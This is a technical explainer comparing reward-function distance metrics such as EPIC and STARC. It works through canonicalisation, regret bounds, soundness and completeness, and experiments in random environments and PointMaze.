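A reward function on |S| states and |A| actions is a list of |S||A||S| numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. Most of these dimensions don't affect the ordering of policies. For each state and action, only the average over next states matters, so S'-redistribution accounts for |S||A|(|S| − 1) dimensions. Shaping accounts for another |S|, one for the potential of each state. That leaves

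|S||A||S| − |S||A|(|S| − 1) − |S| = |S|(|A| − 1)

On a ten-by-ten grid with four actions, 40,000 dimensions shrink to 300. In the two-state example, 8 shrink to 2.

The two remaining numbers can be the advantage of moving in A and the advantage of staying in B, both for the random policy, since the other two advantages are their negatives. Each reward is then a point on a sheet of paper. R1 is at (0.5, 0.5), R3 at (0.5, −0.5) and R5 at (0.065, 0.365). Dividing by the L2 norm moves every point along a straight line from the centre until it reaches a circle, so only its direction survives:

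- R1, R2 and R4 are at 45°.
- R3 is at −45°, a quarter turn away.
- R5 is at 80°.
- −R1 is at 225°, directly opposite R1.

Trivial rewards stay at the centre. Dividing by the range of returns instead turns the circle into a hexagon but does not change the directions.

The circle also shows where the optimal policy changes. For an agent that starts in A, moving to B and staying there is best for every reward between about 17° and 129°. Moving back and forth is best from about 17° down to −107°, and staying in A is best for the rest. R1 and R5 are 35° apart but share an optimal policy because they are in the same arc.

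### Policies as points in a triangle

Each policy has an occupancy measure, which lists its discounted visits, and a reward function acts as a linear function on the set of these measures. The set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and a finite number of corners, and it has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, the same number that were left over for rewards.

In the two-state example the polytope is a triangle, because two of the four policies that never randomise give the same point. Both stay in A from the start and differ only in what they would do in B, which they never reach.

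| Corner | Visits to A-stay, A-move, B-stay, B-move | Return under R1 | Return under R3 | Return under R5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Move to B and stay | 0, 1, 9, 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Move back and forth | 0, 5.26, 0, 4.74 | 5.26 | 10 | 5.26 |

Every other policy is a point in the triangle, and its return is a weighted average of the three corner returns. We can picture a reward as tilting the triangle so that better policies are higher up. Shaping lifts or lowers the whole triangle, scaling makes the slope steeper, and S'-redistribution leaves the triangle unchanged. Only the direction of the slope determines how policies rank.

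Skalse and colleagues compare this to utility theory. A person's preferences between lotteries determine the utilities of the prizes only up to a positive factor and an added constant, so one can set one prize's utility to zero and the overall size to 1 without changing the preferences. In the two-state example, the three corners behave like three prizes. The comparison isn't exact in general if the prizes are whole trajectories, because policies can't produce every possible lottery over trajectories.

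If two rewards tilt the triangle in different directions, some steps go uphill under one and downhill under the other. Those steps cause regret, and the wider the angle between the two slopes, the more an agent can lose by taking them. Every STARC distance measures this angle up to constant factors, so it bounds worst-case regret from both above and below.

The minimal canonicalisation measures the angle exactly, because it projects each reward onto the plane of the triangle. Other canonicalisations distort the plane, as if one looked at it from the side. They can widen or narrow an angle by a limited factor, but they can't close it completely. The effect on the distances from R1 is considerable:

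| Canonicalisation | R2 and R4 | R3 | R5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| VAL, random policy | 0 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| VAL, always stay | 0 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| VAL, move to B and stay | 0 | 0.91 | 0.20 |

All four agree on which distances are zero, and all four put R5 closer to R1 than R3, but R5's distance varies more than tenfold. With the policy that always stays put, R5's bonus cuts the advantage of moving in A from 10 to 4 and the disadvantage of moving in B from 10 to 4.6. Because both numbers shrink in nearly the same proportion, the direction hardly changes. A STARC distance is hard to interpret without knowing the policy and norms used to calculate it, and distances calculated with different policies or norms shouldn't be ranked together.

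### The dispute over dynamics

All this holds for one set of transition dynamics, whereas Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC not to depend on them. Every STARC distance between R1 and R4 is 0 in the original environment, so these distances don't show how the two rewards differ when the floor is slippery.

Skalse and colleagues don't regard this as a meaningful limitation, because VAL can be computed by sampling from the dynamics without a formula for them, and any reinforcement learning setup allows such sampling. They also argue that if the learned reward is meant for a different environment, one can sample from that environment instead.

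The second reason is a good answer in the two-state example. With the slippery floor's dynamics and the random policy, the VAL distance between R1 and R4 is 0.84, which is larger than the distance between R1 and R3 in the original environment. This is a better-targeted warning than EPIC's 0.53, because it reflects a slip that will happen. If "stay" in A slipped only once in a hundred times, the distance would be 0.01, and R4 would be nearly harmless.

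The reply works for a developer who trains a reward in one simulator and deploys it in another. It fails when the developer can't sample from the deployment environment in advance, which is common when a robot goes from simulation to the real world. It also fails when the dynamics change after deployment, or when the same reward will be used in many environments. In these cases, a small STARC distance in one environment doesn't limit the distance in the next, because S'-redistribution can hide a difference of any size.

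Rare events can make the estimated distance wrong even when the developer can sample from the right environment. Suppose "stay" in A slips 1% of the time, and a faulty reward gives 500 for the slip but otherwise equals R1. The true VAL distance is 0.96, but a sample of 100 attempts to stay contains no slip 37% of the time, and the estimated distance is then 0. EPIC would detect this fault easily, because it draws next states regardless of how likely they are.

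A developer who can list the plausible environments could calculate a STARC distance in each and take the largest, which is still a pseudometric. When the details are unknown but some transitions are clearly impossible, *Calculus on MDPs* lets the user list the transitions that might be possible, without giving their probabilities. On a grid whose walls are unknown, the list could include every step between neighbouring squares and leave out longer jumps. The paper proves that shaping is still the only addition that preserves optimal policies under all dynamics consistent with the list, provided that whenever a state has two possible successors, different actions could lead to them. A distance for this case should therefore remove shaping, leave S'-redistribution alone, and use only the listed transitions.

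The zero-divergence representative does that. If the list contains only the four transitions that can occur in the two-state example, R4 is at distance 0 from R1. Adding the slip from A to B raises the distance to 0.61. The user has to decide whether a slip is conceivable but doesn't have to estimate how often it happens.

Skalse and colleagues also consider distances that ignore the dynamics, which they call "EPIC-like". These distances keep the three choices, but their canonicalisation removes only shaping. They bound the lost return relative to the size of the numbers in the reward function, under any dynamics, but not relative to the range of returns that policies can achieve, which is what a user usually cares about.

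EPIC is still used even where the dynamics are fixed and easy to sample. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) uses it to track how far successive reward designs are from a reference reward in simulated robot tasks. It compares the rewards on 1,024 transitions from a competent policy, with 128 samples for the canonicalisation. A STARC distance would have suited these tasks if the rewards were meant only for those simulators, but it would have required estimating V for every reward.

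## What a distance says about lost return

For EPIC and STARC, a distance of 0 means that two reward functions rank policies in the same order. But a learned reward almost never matches the true one exactly. A developer who measures a distance of 0.1 needs to know how much return an agent could lose by optimising the learned reward. A regret bound converts the distance into an upper limit on that loss. Both metrics have one, but they measure the loss relative to different quantities.

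### EPIC's regret bound

Let R_A be the true reward and R_B the learned one, and let π_A and π_B be optimal policies for each. If D is the EPIC distance between the two rewards, Gleave and colleagues prove that

J_A(π_A) − J_A(π_B) ≤ 16K‖R_A‖₂D / (1 − γ)

The left side is the regret from following π_B when R_A is the true reward. On the right, ‖R_A‖₂ is the typical size of the true reward, measured as the square root of its average squared value over the coverage distribution.

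K measures how well the coverage distribution covers the transitions that the two optimal policies make. At every time step, each policy's probability of making a given transition must be at most K times that transition's probability under the coverage distribution. If an optimal policy is certain to make a particular transition on its first step, and that transition has probability 1/8 under the coverage distribution, K is at least 8. If the coverage distribution leaves out a transition that either policy makes, no K is large enough and the theorem gives no limit. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to exploit thin coverage of this kind.

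The transition dynamics affect the bound only through K. With uniform coverage, K is at most |S|²|A| whatever the dynamics are, so the bound holds even in untested environments. Because the distance is symmetric, it also limits the loss under R_B from following π_A.

The proof has four steps:

1. **Standardise both rewards.** Divide each canonical reward by its norm. The EPIC distance is half the L2 distance between the results. An average absolute difference is never larger than the root-mean-square difference, so the two standardised rewards differ by at most 2D on average over the coverage.
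2. **Follow one policy.** At each time step, either optimal policy makes any transition at most K times as often as the coverage does. The expected difference between the two rewards is therefore at most 2KD per step, which adds up to 2KD/(1 − γ) after discounting.
3. **Compare the two policies.** Under the standardised R_B, π_B does at least as well as π_A. Switching to the standardised R_A changes each policy's return by at most 2KD/(1 − γ), so π_B can now fall behind by at most twice that, or 4KD/(1 − γ).
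4. **Undo the standardisation.** Multiply by the norm of the canonical R_A. The canonical reward is a sum of four terms, none with a larger norm than R_A itself, so its norm is at most 4‖R_A‖₂. This gives the factor of 16.

Nyanhongo and colleagues adapted this argument to SRRD, whose canonical reward has eight terms instead of four, so the last step has more terms to add up, but DARD has no such bound.

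### How loose the bound is

In the two-state example with uniform distributions, each of the eight transitions has a share of 1/8. An agent that optimises R1 or R3 always moves from A to B on its first step, so K = 8. Half of R1's eight rewards are 1 and the rest are 0, which gives ‖R1‖₂ = √½ ≈ 0.71. The EPIC distance between R1 and R3 is also 0.71, and 1/(1 − γ) is 10. The bound is

16 × 8 × 0.71 × 0.71 × 10 ≈ 640

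The actual regret from optimising R3 is 4.74, and no policy can lose more than 10. The bound falls below 10 only if the distance is less than about 0.011, which requires a correlation above 0.9997.

Most of the slack comes from step 4, which assumes that the canonical form of R1 has a norm of up to 2.83. Its actual norm is 0.5, and using that value lowers the bound from 640 to 113. Also using the actual average difference in step 1 lowers it to 80. The remaining slack comes mostly from step 2, which assumes that each policy encounters disagreements between the two rewards as often as K allows. Under that assumption, each policy's return can differ by up to 40 between the two canonical rewards, but the actual differences are 9 and 4.74.

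The bound is loose partly because it has to hold in every environment. For R1 and R4, it is about 480. It has to cover both the original environment, where optimising R4 loses no return, and the slippery floor, where it loses 6.6.

The bound gets looser in larger environments. On a ten-by-ten grid with four actions and uniform coverage, K can be as large as 40,000. If every reward is 1 or −1, returns can differ by at most 2/(1 − γ), so when K is 40,000 the bound is informative only for distances below 2/(16 × 40,000), or about 0.000003.

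No learned reward comes that close. In the maze experiments of Gleave and colleagues, the closest was at a distance of 0.036 from the true reward. Yet the distances predicted performance. Rewards learned by regression and from preferences, at distances of 0.036 and 0.069, trained agents about as good as those trained on the true reward. The two rewards from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, on which new agents had failed, were much farther away, at 0.57 and 0.78. The same pattern held in a second maze with the wall moved, although Gleave and colleagues had measured the distances only in the first. The distances did not predict which of the two closest rewards would do better in the second maze. Agents trained on the preference reward scored −5.0 and those trained on the regression reward −6.3, although the regression reward was closer to the true one.

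### Continuous environments

When states and actions are continuous, there is often no finite K. An optimal policy might follow a single path to its goal, and a coverage distribution spread over the whole space gives that path zero probability. One could then change the reward along the path by any amount without changing the EPIC distance.

Gleave and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the rewards are Lipschitz, meaning that they change by at most L for each unit of distance between transitions. If two such rewards nearly agree in the area around the path, they can't differ much on the path. The bound becomes

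regret ≤ 16‖R_A‖₂ × (αD/(1 − γ) + L Σ γᵗB(t))

B(t) comes from the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one has to move probability, on average, to turn one distribution into another. Here the starting distribution is the coverage distribution, and the target is the distribution of transitions that an optimal policy makes at step t. B(t) is the larger of the results for the two policies. The number α, which is at least 1, relaxes the requirement by letting each region of the coverage distribution supply up to α times its own probability. A larger α makes B(t) smaller but multiplies the distance D, so α has the same role as K in the finite case. L has to describe the standardised rewards, because otherwise multiplying a reward by 10 would multiply its returns by 10 but part of the bound by 100.

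The second term doesn't depend on D, so the formula seems to allow some regret even at a distance of 0. A separate theorem rules this out if the coverage density has a positive minimum. A Lipschitz function that is large at one point must also be large nearby, which raises its average. So as the average difference between the rewards goes to zero, the largest difference does too, and so does the regret.

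### Sound and complete distances

Skalse and colleagues want a stronger guarantee than EPIC's. It should cover any two policies, not only optimal ones, and express the loss as a share of the range of achievable returns, max J − min J.

Let R be the true reward, R' the reward that the agent optimises, and J and J' the corresponding expected returns. Suppose that training takes the agent from a policy π to a policy π' that is at least as good according to R', so that J'(π') ≥ J'(π). A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that, for all rewards R and R' and all such pairs of policies,

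J(π) − J(π') ≤ U × (max J − min J) × d(R, R')

It is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for all R and R', at least one such pair has

J(π) − J(π') ≥ L × (max J − min J) × d(R, R')

A complete distance must also be 0 between any two trivial rewards. U and L may depend on the environment but not on the rewards.

A small value of a sound distance rules out a large loss, and a large value of a complete distance means a large loss is possible. The table compares several rewards with R1, and losses are expressed as a share of R1's range of 10. The STARC distances use the minimal canonicalisation.

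| Reward | EPIC | STARC | Loss at the optimum | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2 (shaped copy) | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| R3 (pays for changing state) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 47% | 95% |
| R4 (impossible bonus) | 0.53 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| R5 (pays 0.6 for staying in A) | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0% | 60% |
| −R1 (opposite task) | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The worst case for R3 starts with the best policy for R1, which has a return of 1 under R3. A second policy stays in A forever with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves back and forth. It also has a return of 1 under R3, but only 0.53 under R1. Training on R3 therefore does not favor the first policy over the second, though switching to the second would lose 9.47 of a possible 10 under R1.

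R5 has the same optimal policy as R1, so an agent that optimises R5 perfectly loses no return under R1. But two policies with a return of 6 under R5 have different returns under R1. Staying in A has a return of 0, while a mixture of moving back and forth (84% of the time) and settling in B (16%) still has a return of 6.

### Why STARC distances are both

The proof of soundness starts like EPIC's. If two standardised rewards are close, every policy has nearly the same return under both. So if one policy has a higher return than another under R', its return under the standardised R can be only slightly lower than the other's. Multiplying this difference by the norm of the canonical R undoes the standardisation.

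EPIC's proof replaces that norm with the size of R, while STARC's replaces it with a multiple of the range of returns. STARC can do this because the range is itself a norm on its canonical rewards, and any two norms on a finite-dimensional space are within constant factors of each other. This step depends on canonicalization removing S'-redistribution. Without that, a trivial reward could have a nonzero canonical form, whose norm would be positive but whose range would be zero, so no multiple of the range could bound the norm.

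Completeness can be proved by treating rewards as slopes on the polytope of policies. The angle between two slopes is at least proportional to the distance between the rewards. The polytope has some thickness in every direction, so a small ball fits inside it. Because the slopes differ, this ball has a diameter along which J' stays constant while J changes by an amount that grows with the angle. The policies at the two ends are equally good under R' but not under R, so going from the better one to the worse one produces the required loss.

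A short argument then proves that any two sound and complete distances agree up to constant factors. Let W be the worst-case loss as a share of the range. If d₁ is complete and d₂ is sound, then

L₁d₁ ≤ W ≤ U₂d₂

so d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂. Exchanging the two distances gives the opposite inequality. Mathematicians call such distances bilipschitz equivalent. Skalse and colleagues conclude that STARC is essentially a complete answer to the question of how to measure the difference between rewards, and that nobody should expect to improve on it substantially.

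That conclusion doesn't account for the size of the constants. The worst-case loss for R1 and R5 is 60%, but the distance between them is 0.37 with the minimal canonicalisation and only 0.03 with Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL) under the policy that always stays put. U must therefore be at least 17 for the VAL distance.

With the minimal canonicalisation, the smallest possible U is twice the longest side of the triangle of policies divided by its smallest height, or 2 × 13.5/9.4 ≈ 2.9. A STARC distance below about 0.35 guarantees that the agent can't lose everything, whereas EPIC's bound gives that guarantee only for an EPIC distance below 0.011. Even following the general proof step by step gives a U of only 4.2 in this environment.

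### Why EPIC is not sound

The size of a reward function can be very large even when the range of achievable returns is tiny, because the large rewards may be on transitions that don't affect how policies compare. EPIC's bound on lost return grows with the size of the reward, so it still holds in such cases. It would not always hold if that size were replaced by a constant multiple of the range of returns.

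We can show this in the two-state example by adding 1,000 to both R1 and its opposite, −R1, on the impossible transition (A, stay, B). The agent can never collect this bonus, so the two rewards still describe opposite tasks, and optimising one loses all 10 points of return under the other. But the shared bonus now dominates both canonical forms, so the EPIC distance is 0.0018, and a larger bonus would bring it arbitrarily close to zero. EPIC's bound still holds because ‖R‖₂ has risen to about 354, which raises the limit on regret to about 810. The STARC distance between the two rewards is 1, the maximum.

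Skalse and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that EPIC and all other EPIC-like distances, meaning those that remove only shaping and scale, are unsound in every environment. They also give a weaker bound for these distances, relative to the size of R, which extends EPIC's original bound to any pair of policies.

The same two rewards show a problem with a common way of tightening EPIC's bound. Gleave and colleagues point out that leaving impossible transitions out of the coverage makes K smaller. If the coverage is uniform over the four possible transitions, K falls from 8 to 4. The size of the true reward, measured on those transitions, is again 0.71, because none of them includes the bonus. If the canonicalisation still draws states and actions uniformly, the EPIC distance is 0.0022 and the formula limits the lost return to 1.0, but the actual loss is 10.

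The formula fails because step 4 of the proof assumes the coverage distribution draws the state, action and next state independently, from the same distributions as the canonicalisation. With any other coverage distribution, the averages can bring in large rewards that ‖R‖₂ does not include. A user who leaves impossible transitions out of the coverage distribution may get a more relevant distance but can't rely on this guarantee.

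### What to compare a loss with

Skalse and colleagues argue that a loss of return can't be judged by its size alone, because the scale of a reward function is arbitrary. The loss should instead be compared with the difference in return between the best and worst policies. If that difference is only slightly larger than the loss, the loss is severe, whatever the scale of the reward function.

The argument for scaling by ‖R‖₂, as EPIC does, is that it can be calculated without knowing the dynamics. The range of returns depends on the environment, and EPIC is meant to work when the environment is unknown. EPIC's small distance between the two rewards with the bonus of 1,000 is also reasonable if the floor might become slippery. The best policy under either reward would then be to keep returning to A for the bonus, as under R4, and the two rewards would differ only by amounts that are small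 compared with the bonus.

Measuring a loss as a fraction of the range can also make a small loss look large. If a reward is in dollars and the returns of the best and worst policies differ by a cent, the worst policy loses 100% of the range but only one cent.

For a single known environment, the range is usually the better measure, since a limit of 810 is useless when the most that can be lost is 10. When the environment is unknown, only EPIC's guarantee is available, but it limits the loss in units of the reward, so we can't tell from it whether that loss is large for the task.

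### No lower bound holds in every environment

EPIC isn't complete either, since it can give a positive distance between two rewards that rank all policies in the same order. Gleave and colleagues argue that no distance could give a lower bound on regret in every environment. If the agent moves to a random next state whatever it does, all policies have the same return, so the regret is zero however much the two rewards differ.

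For example, if "stay" and "move" were both equally likely to lead to A or B, the agent's choices would have no effect on its return under either R1 or R3. The agent would lose no return by optimising R3 instead of R1, although the EPIC distance between them is 0.71.

The argument applies only to rewards that, like these two, depend on just the states before and after each step. If choosing "move" were itself rewarded, policies would still differ in return when next states are random. But one pair of rewards is enough to rule out a universal lower bound.

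This is consistent with the completeness of STARC, because a STARC distance is calculated for one environment. With random next states, R1 and R3 are both trivial, so their STARC distance is 0. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* likewise notes that soundness is relative to a particular choice of dynamics and discount factor.

### How much the guarantees are worth

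The soundness and completeness theorems guarantee that U and L exist, but not that U is small or L is large. The proofs obtain them by multiplying several other constants, some of which depend on the shape of the policy polytope. In a large environment, calculating that shape would be much harder than estimating the distance. EPIC's K is also hard to calculate, because its exact value depends on what both optimal policies do, and a direct comparison is supposed to make finding that out unnecessary. K can be replaced by its uniform limit |S|²|A|, but this makes the bound useless in all but the smallest environments.

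U can be large even in a simple environment. Suppose an agent has two actions, and each step takes it to a common state with probability 0.999 or a rare state with probability 0.001, regardless of its action. The true reward gives 1 for the right action in the rare state and 0 otherwise. The learned reward is the same, except that it also gives 0.002 for one of the actions in the common state. With VAL and a random policy, the STARC distance between the two rewards is only 0.001.

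But the agent visits the common state about a thousand times as often, so under the learned reward the small bonus outweighs everything that happens in the rare state. Training could replace a policy that acts correctly in the rare state with one that collects the bonus and always acts wrongly there. The return under the learned reward would rise, but the agent would lose all the true return it could have had. U must therefore be at least 1,000 in this environment.

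The example also shows that a worst case over all pairs of policies can be pessimistic. An agent that fully optimises the learned reward would collect the small bonus and also act correctly in the rare state, so it would lose no return. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is fairly strong and that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

EPIC's upper bound on regret can't justify ranking reward models by their distance to the true reward, because the reward with the higher bound may still have the lower regret. For example, R4 is farther from R1 than R5 is under EPIC, but R4's worst-case loss is 0% and R5's is 60%. Some summaries rank reward models this way anyway. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes EPIC's upper bound and adds that lower EPIC distances to the true reward indicate a better reward model.

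STARC's two-sided guarantee lets us rank some reward functions by worst-case loss, but only when their distances from R are far enough apart. If d(R, R'') is more than U/L times d(R, R'), then R'' must have the larger worst-case loss. For smaller ratios, the theorems don't determine which loss is larger. Experiments are needed to find out whether the larger distance usually goes with the larger loss.

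### A test in random environments

Skalse and colleagues tested how well 223 pseudometrics, including regret itself, track regret in small random environments. Each environment had 32 states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.95. An action led to about five plausible next states on average, so that the agent's choices mattered.

They generated pairs of reward functions with random values for every transition, including impossible ones. They then modified some of the rewards by making them sparse, rescaling them, adding constants, or applying random shaping. Two independent random rewards are nearly always uncorrelated, so most distances would have been about the same. To get a wider spread, they moved from the first reward of each pair to the second in 16 equal steps and compared the first reward with the reward at each step. With 192 environments and 16 pairs in each, this produced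 49,152 comparisons.

For each comparison, they found the optimal policy for each reward, measured its regret under the other reward as a share of the range of returns, and averaged the two results. This measures the loss at the optimum, not the worst-case loss that soundness and completeness refer to. A pair like R1 and R5 would have zero regret by this measure, so even an ideal STARC distance wouldn't track it perfectly.

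The distances combined different canonicalisations with different norms for the second and third steps of the recipe. Besides the L1 and L2 norms, Skalse and colleagues tried L∞, which uses only the largest value, and versions of all three that weight each transition by its probability. The table shows correlations with regret:

| Canonicalisation | L2 for both steps | L1 for both steps | Best combination |
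|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.861 |
| VAL without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.800 | 0.876 |
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.873 |

VAL had a clear advantage with the L2 norm, which the original versions of EPIC and DARD use. It also did better than EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms.

The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a non-STARC distance, a version of VAL that removes shaping but not S'-redistribution. It uses the L1 norm for the second step and the weighted L1 norm for the third. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the weighting has much the same effect as removing S'-redistribution, because it gives impossible transitions zero weight and unlikely ones little weight. The same two norms raised DARD's correlation to 0.861, slightly above that of VAL with L2. Much of STARC's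 advantage in this test may therefore come from ignoring transitions that don't occur, which simpler methods can also do.

A bad choice of norms can make a distance a poor predictor of lost return. EPIC's canonicalisation had a correlation of only 0.052 when Skalse and colleagues normalised with the weighted L∞ norm and measured the distance with the unweighted one. This is probably because the weighted norm ignores impossible transitions, while the unweighted distance depends on the single largest difference, which may well occur on an impossible transition. VAL reached 0.816 with the same two norms, because its canonical reward does not depend on the next state.

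Skipping the second step, normalisation, was nearly as harmful. With L2 as the final distance, EPIC's canonicalisation without normalisation had a correlation of 0.122, compared with 0.618 for normalisation without canonicalisation. This is partly because the test gave most rewards a random scale.

Correlations for normalised VAL distances ranged from 0.707 to 0.873. These are all STARC distances, so in theory they are equivalent up to constant factors, but the choice of norms affected accuracy more than switching from EPIC to VAL with L2 did.

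The 49,152 comparisons are not all independent, since they come from 3,072 pairs of rewards in 192 environments. The random environments have no walls, goals or long routes, and their impossible transitions have the same kind of random rewards as the possible ones. A learned reward in a structured task may have quite different errors. The experiment left out the minimal canonicalisation because it required too much computation even with 32 states.

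## Choosing the transitions on which rewards are compared

Two reward functions can be close on one set of transitions and far apart on another. Suppose we compare R1 with R3 on a sample in which a fraction p of the transitions start in B and the rest start in A, with "stay" and "move" equally common in both states. The canonical rewards, still computed with uniform distributions, agree on every transition out of A and have opposite signs on every transition out of B. Their correlation is therefore (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p, and the EPIC distance is √p:

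| Share of the sample that starts in B | EPIC distance between R1 and R3 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 |
| 10% | 0.32 |
| 1% | 0.10 |
| 0% | 0 |

An agent that optimises R3 loses 4.74 in all four cases. The square root makes the distance fairly sensitive to rare disagreements, but disagreements missing from the sample have no effect.

A narrow sample can also make the distance undefined. The best policy for R1 moves from A to B and then stays there, and both transitions have a canonical reward of 0.5 under R1. A correlation requires the rewards to vary, so the distance can't be computed from this policy's transitions alone.

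### Where the distributions enter

EPIC canonicalises each reward function using averages over states and actions from D_S and D_A, which removes the shaping. It then correlates the results on transitions from the coverage distribution D. If neither D_S nor D includes a particular state, the rewards for entering or leaving it don't affect the distance.

A wrong reward value affects the correlation directly only when D draws that transition. Canonicalisation also spreads the error to every transition that leaves or enters the state where the faulty transition starts, as in the earlier calculation for R4. The spread error is proportional to the probability of drawing the faulty transition's action and next state from D_A and D_S. Gleave and colleagues therefore advise making D_S and D_A broad, so that no single transition has much weight in the averages.

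The following table shows how much this matters for R4's bonus of 4 on (A, stay, B). The coverage is always uniform over the four possible transitions, and only D_S changes:

| Share of D_S in B | Largest change to another canonical reward | EPIC distance between R1 and R4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 1.45 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 1.96 | 0.81 |

The correlation never includes the transition with the bonus, but the distance still varies from 0.12 to 0.81, depending on how often canonicalisation draws B as the next state.

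Gleave and colleagues let the user choose D separately from D_S and D_A. Skalse and colleagues point out that this breaks some of the theory, because several proofs assume that D draws the state, action and next state independently from D_S, D_A and D_S. With any other D, EPIC still ignores shaping and scale and still obeys the triangle inequality, but two other results fail:

- The two versions of EPIC, one based on correlation and the other on normalised L2 distance, no longer agree exactly. Over the four possible transitions, they put R1 and R4 0.67 and 0.68 apart.
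- The regret bound can fail, as it did for the two opposite rewards with a shared bonus of 1,000.

The second failure matters in practice because it affects the usual way of computing EPIC. Outside the gridworld, Gleave and colleagues took D from an agent's transitions and obtained D_S and D_A by separately listing the states and actions in those transitions. The regret theorem doesn't strictly cover these experiments, so the evidence for EPIC there is how well the distances predicted returns.

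### Four learned rewards in a maze

Gleave and colleagues tested how much the choice of transitions matters in PointMaze, where an agent has to get round a wall to reach a goal. They collected transitions from three sources:

- an agent acting at random, which covers a broad range of transitions
- an expert trained on the true reward, whose transitions are concentrated around the goal
- a mixture, which switches between random and expert behaviour with a probability of 0.05 at each step, or about every 20 steps

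The experiment compared the true reward with four learned ones. One was trained by regression on the true reward values, and another on preferences between five-step stretches of behaviour. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning produced the other two, one of which depends only on the state and the other on the state and action. Each distance was estimated 30 times, with 32,768 transitions for the correlation and the same number of samples for the canonicalisation.

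They also trained nine new agents on each reward in the original maze and nine in an altered maze, where the wall had moved so that a policy for the original maze would run into it. The table shows the EPIC distances from the true reward, all measured in the original maze, and the agents' average returns under the true reward. The last row is a hand-built reward called Mirage.

| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture | Return, original maze | Return, altered maze |
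|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

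EPIC ranks the four learned rewards in the same order with all three sources of transitions, and each reward's distance varies by less than a factor of two. The two baselines, NPEC and ERC, are less stable. NPEC puts the state-only adversarial reward 96 times as far from the true reward as the preference reward with random transitions, but only twice as far with expert transitions. The same ratio falls from 22 to 1.5 for ERC and stays between 5 and 8 for EPIC.

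Gleave and colleagues also saved unfinished versions of each reward during reward learning and trained agents on them, and small distances still went with good returns. But in the altered maze, agents trained on the preference reward did better than agents trained on the true reward, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Return therefore depends partly on how easy a reward is to learn from, so even a perfect distance would not predict it exactly.

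This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that the choice of transitions doesn't matter. The four rewards were easy to rank, with two at 0.1 or below and two at 0.4 or above. D_S and D_A also came from the same transitions as D, so the experiment changed all three distributions at once and can't show which matters most.

### Mirage

Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to make these distances fail. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one state, which is on the opposite side of the wall from the agent. There, Mirage is higher than the true reward is at the goal. An agent acting at random rarely reaches that state, and the expert is even less likely to, because the state isn't near the best route to the goal.

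With random transitions, Mirage is only 0.017 from the true reward, closer than any of the learned rewards. A developer who relied on this figure would have chosen Mirage as the best of the five, yet agents trained on it scored −30.4, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. With expert transitions, Mirage's distance is 0.00005, the same as the estimated distance between the true reward and itself.

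Only the mixture exposes Mirage, at a distance of 0.397. It works because it combines expert and random steps within an episode. The expert steps often take the agent round the wall, and the random steps then take it off the direct route. A sample of half random and half expert episodes would have contained even fewer visits to the mirage than random episodes alone.

On the random transitions, one sign of trouble was the wide 95% confidence interval for Mirage's distance, which ran from 0.0035 to 0.035. The intervals for the four learned rewards were within 1% of their means. Mirage's interval was probably wide because some batches included a few visits to the mirage and others included none. A wide interval for one reward is therefore a reason to look for rare, extreme values. There was no such sign on the expert's transitions, where even the upper end of the interval was 0.00009.

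### Deliberately bad distributions

Gleave and colleagues also computed the distances with four distributions that they considered pathological:

- **Independent:** the state, action and next state are separate draws from the random agent's transitions.
- **Noise:** every component of the state and next state comes from a standard normal distribution, and actions are uniformly random.
- **Jail:** a random agent cannot leave a square 0.09 wide, and the goal is 0.5 away.
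- **Wrong corner:** a policy heads for the corner opposite the goal.

| Reward | Independent | Noise | Jail | Wrong corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.128 | 0.398 | 0.705 | 0.206 |
| Preferences | 0.147 | 0.433 | 0.463 | 0.349 |
| Adversarial, state only | 0.573 | 0.541 | 0.713 | 0.710 |
| Adversarial, state and action | 0.771 | 0.628 | 0.558 | 0.669 |
| Mirage | 0.042 | 0.00006 | 0.00003 | 0.00005 |

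According to the paper's text, EPIC's ranking changes under only one of these distributions, but the figures show changes under two. In Jail, the learned rewards from closest to farthest are preferences, adversarial with state and action, regression, and adversarial with state only. With the wrong-corner policy, the two adversarial rewards swap places, and their confidence intervals are far too narrow for this to be chance.

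The second change is less serious, because both adversarial rewards are bad and the two good ones still come first. If we count only the cases where a bad reward ranks ahead of a good one, EPIC does fail only once, but so does ERC, although the text says that ERC's ranking changes in every case. (ERC needs complete episodes, so it applies only to Jail and the wrong corner.) If we count every change of order, EPIC, NPEC and ERC each have two. So the test doesn't support the text's suggestion that EPIC keeps its ranking more often than NPEC, although NPEC's errors are worse.

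Jail probably distorts the distances because the true reward hardly varies within such a small square. Correlation measures errors relative to that variation, so small errors in a network look large. Regression trained good agents, yet under Jail its distance from the true reward is 0.705, about the same as an unrelated reward's would be.

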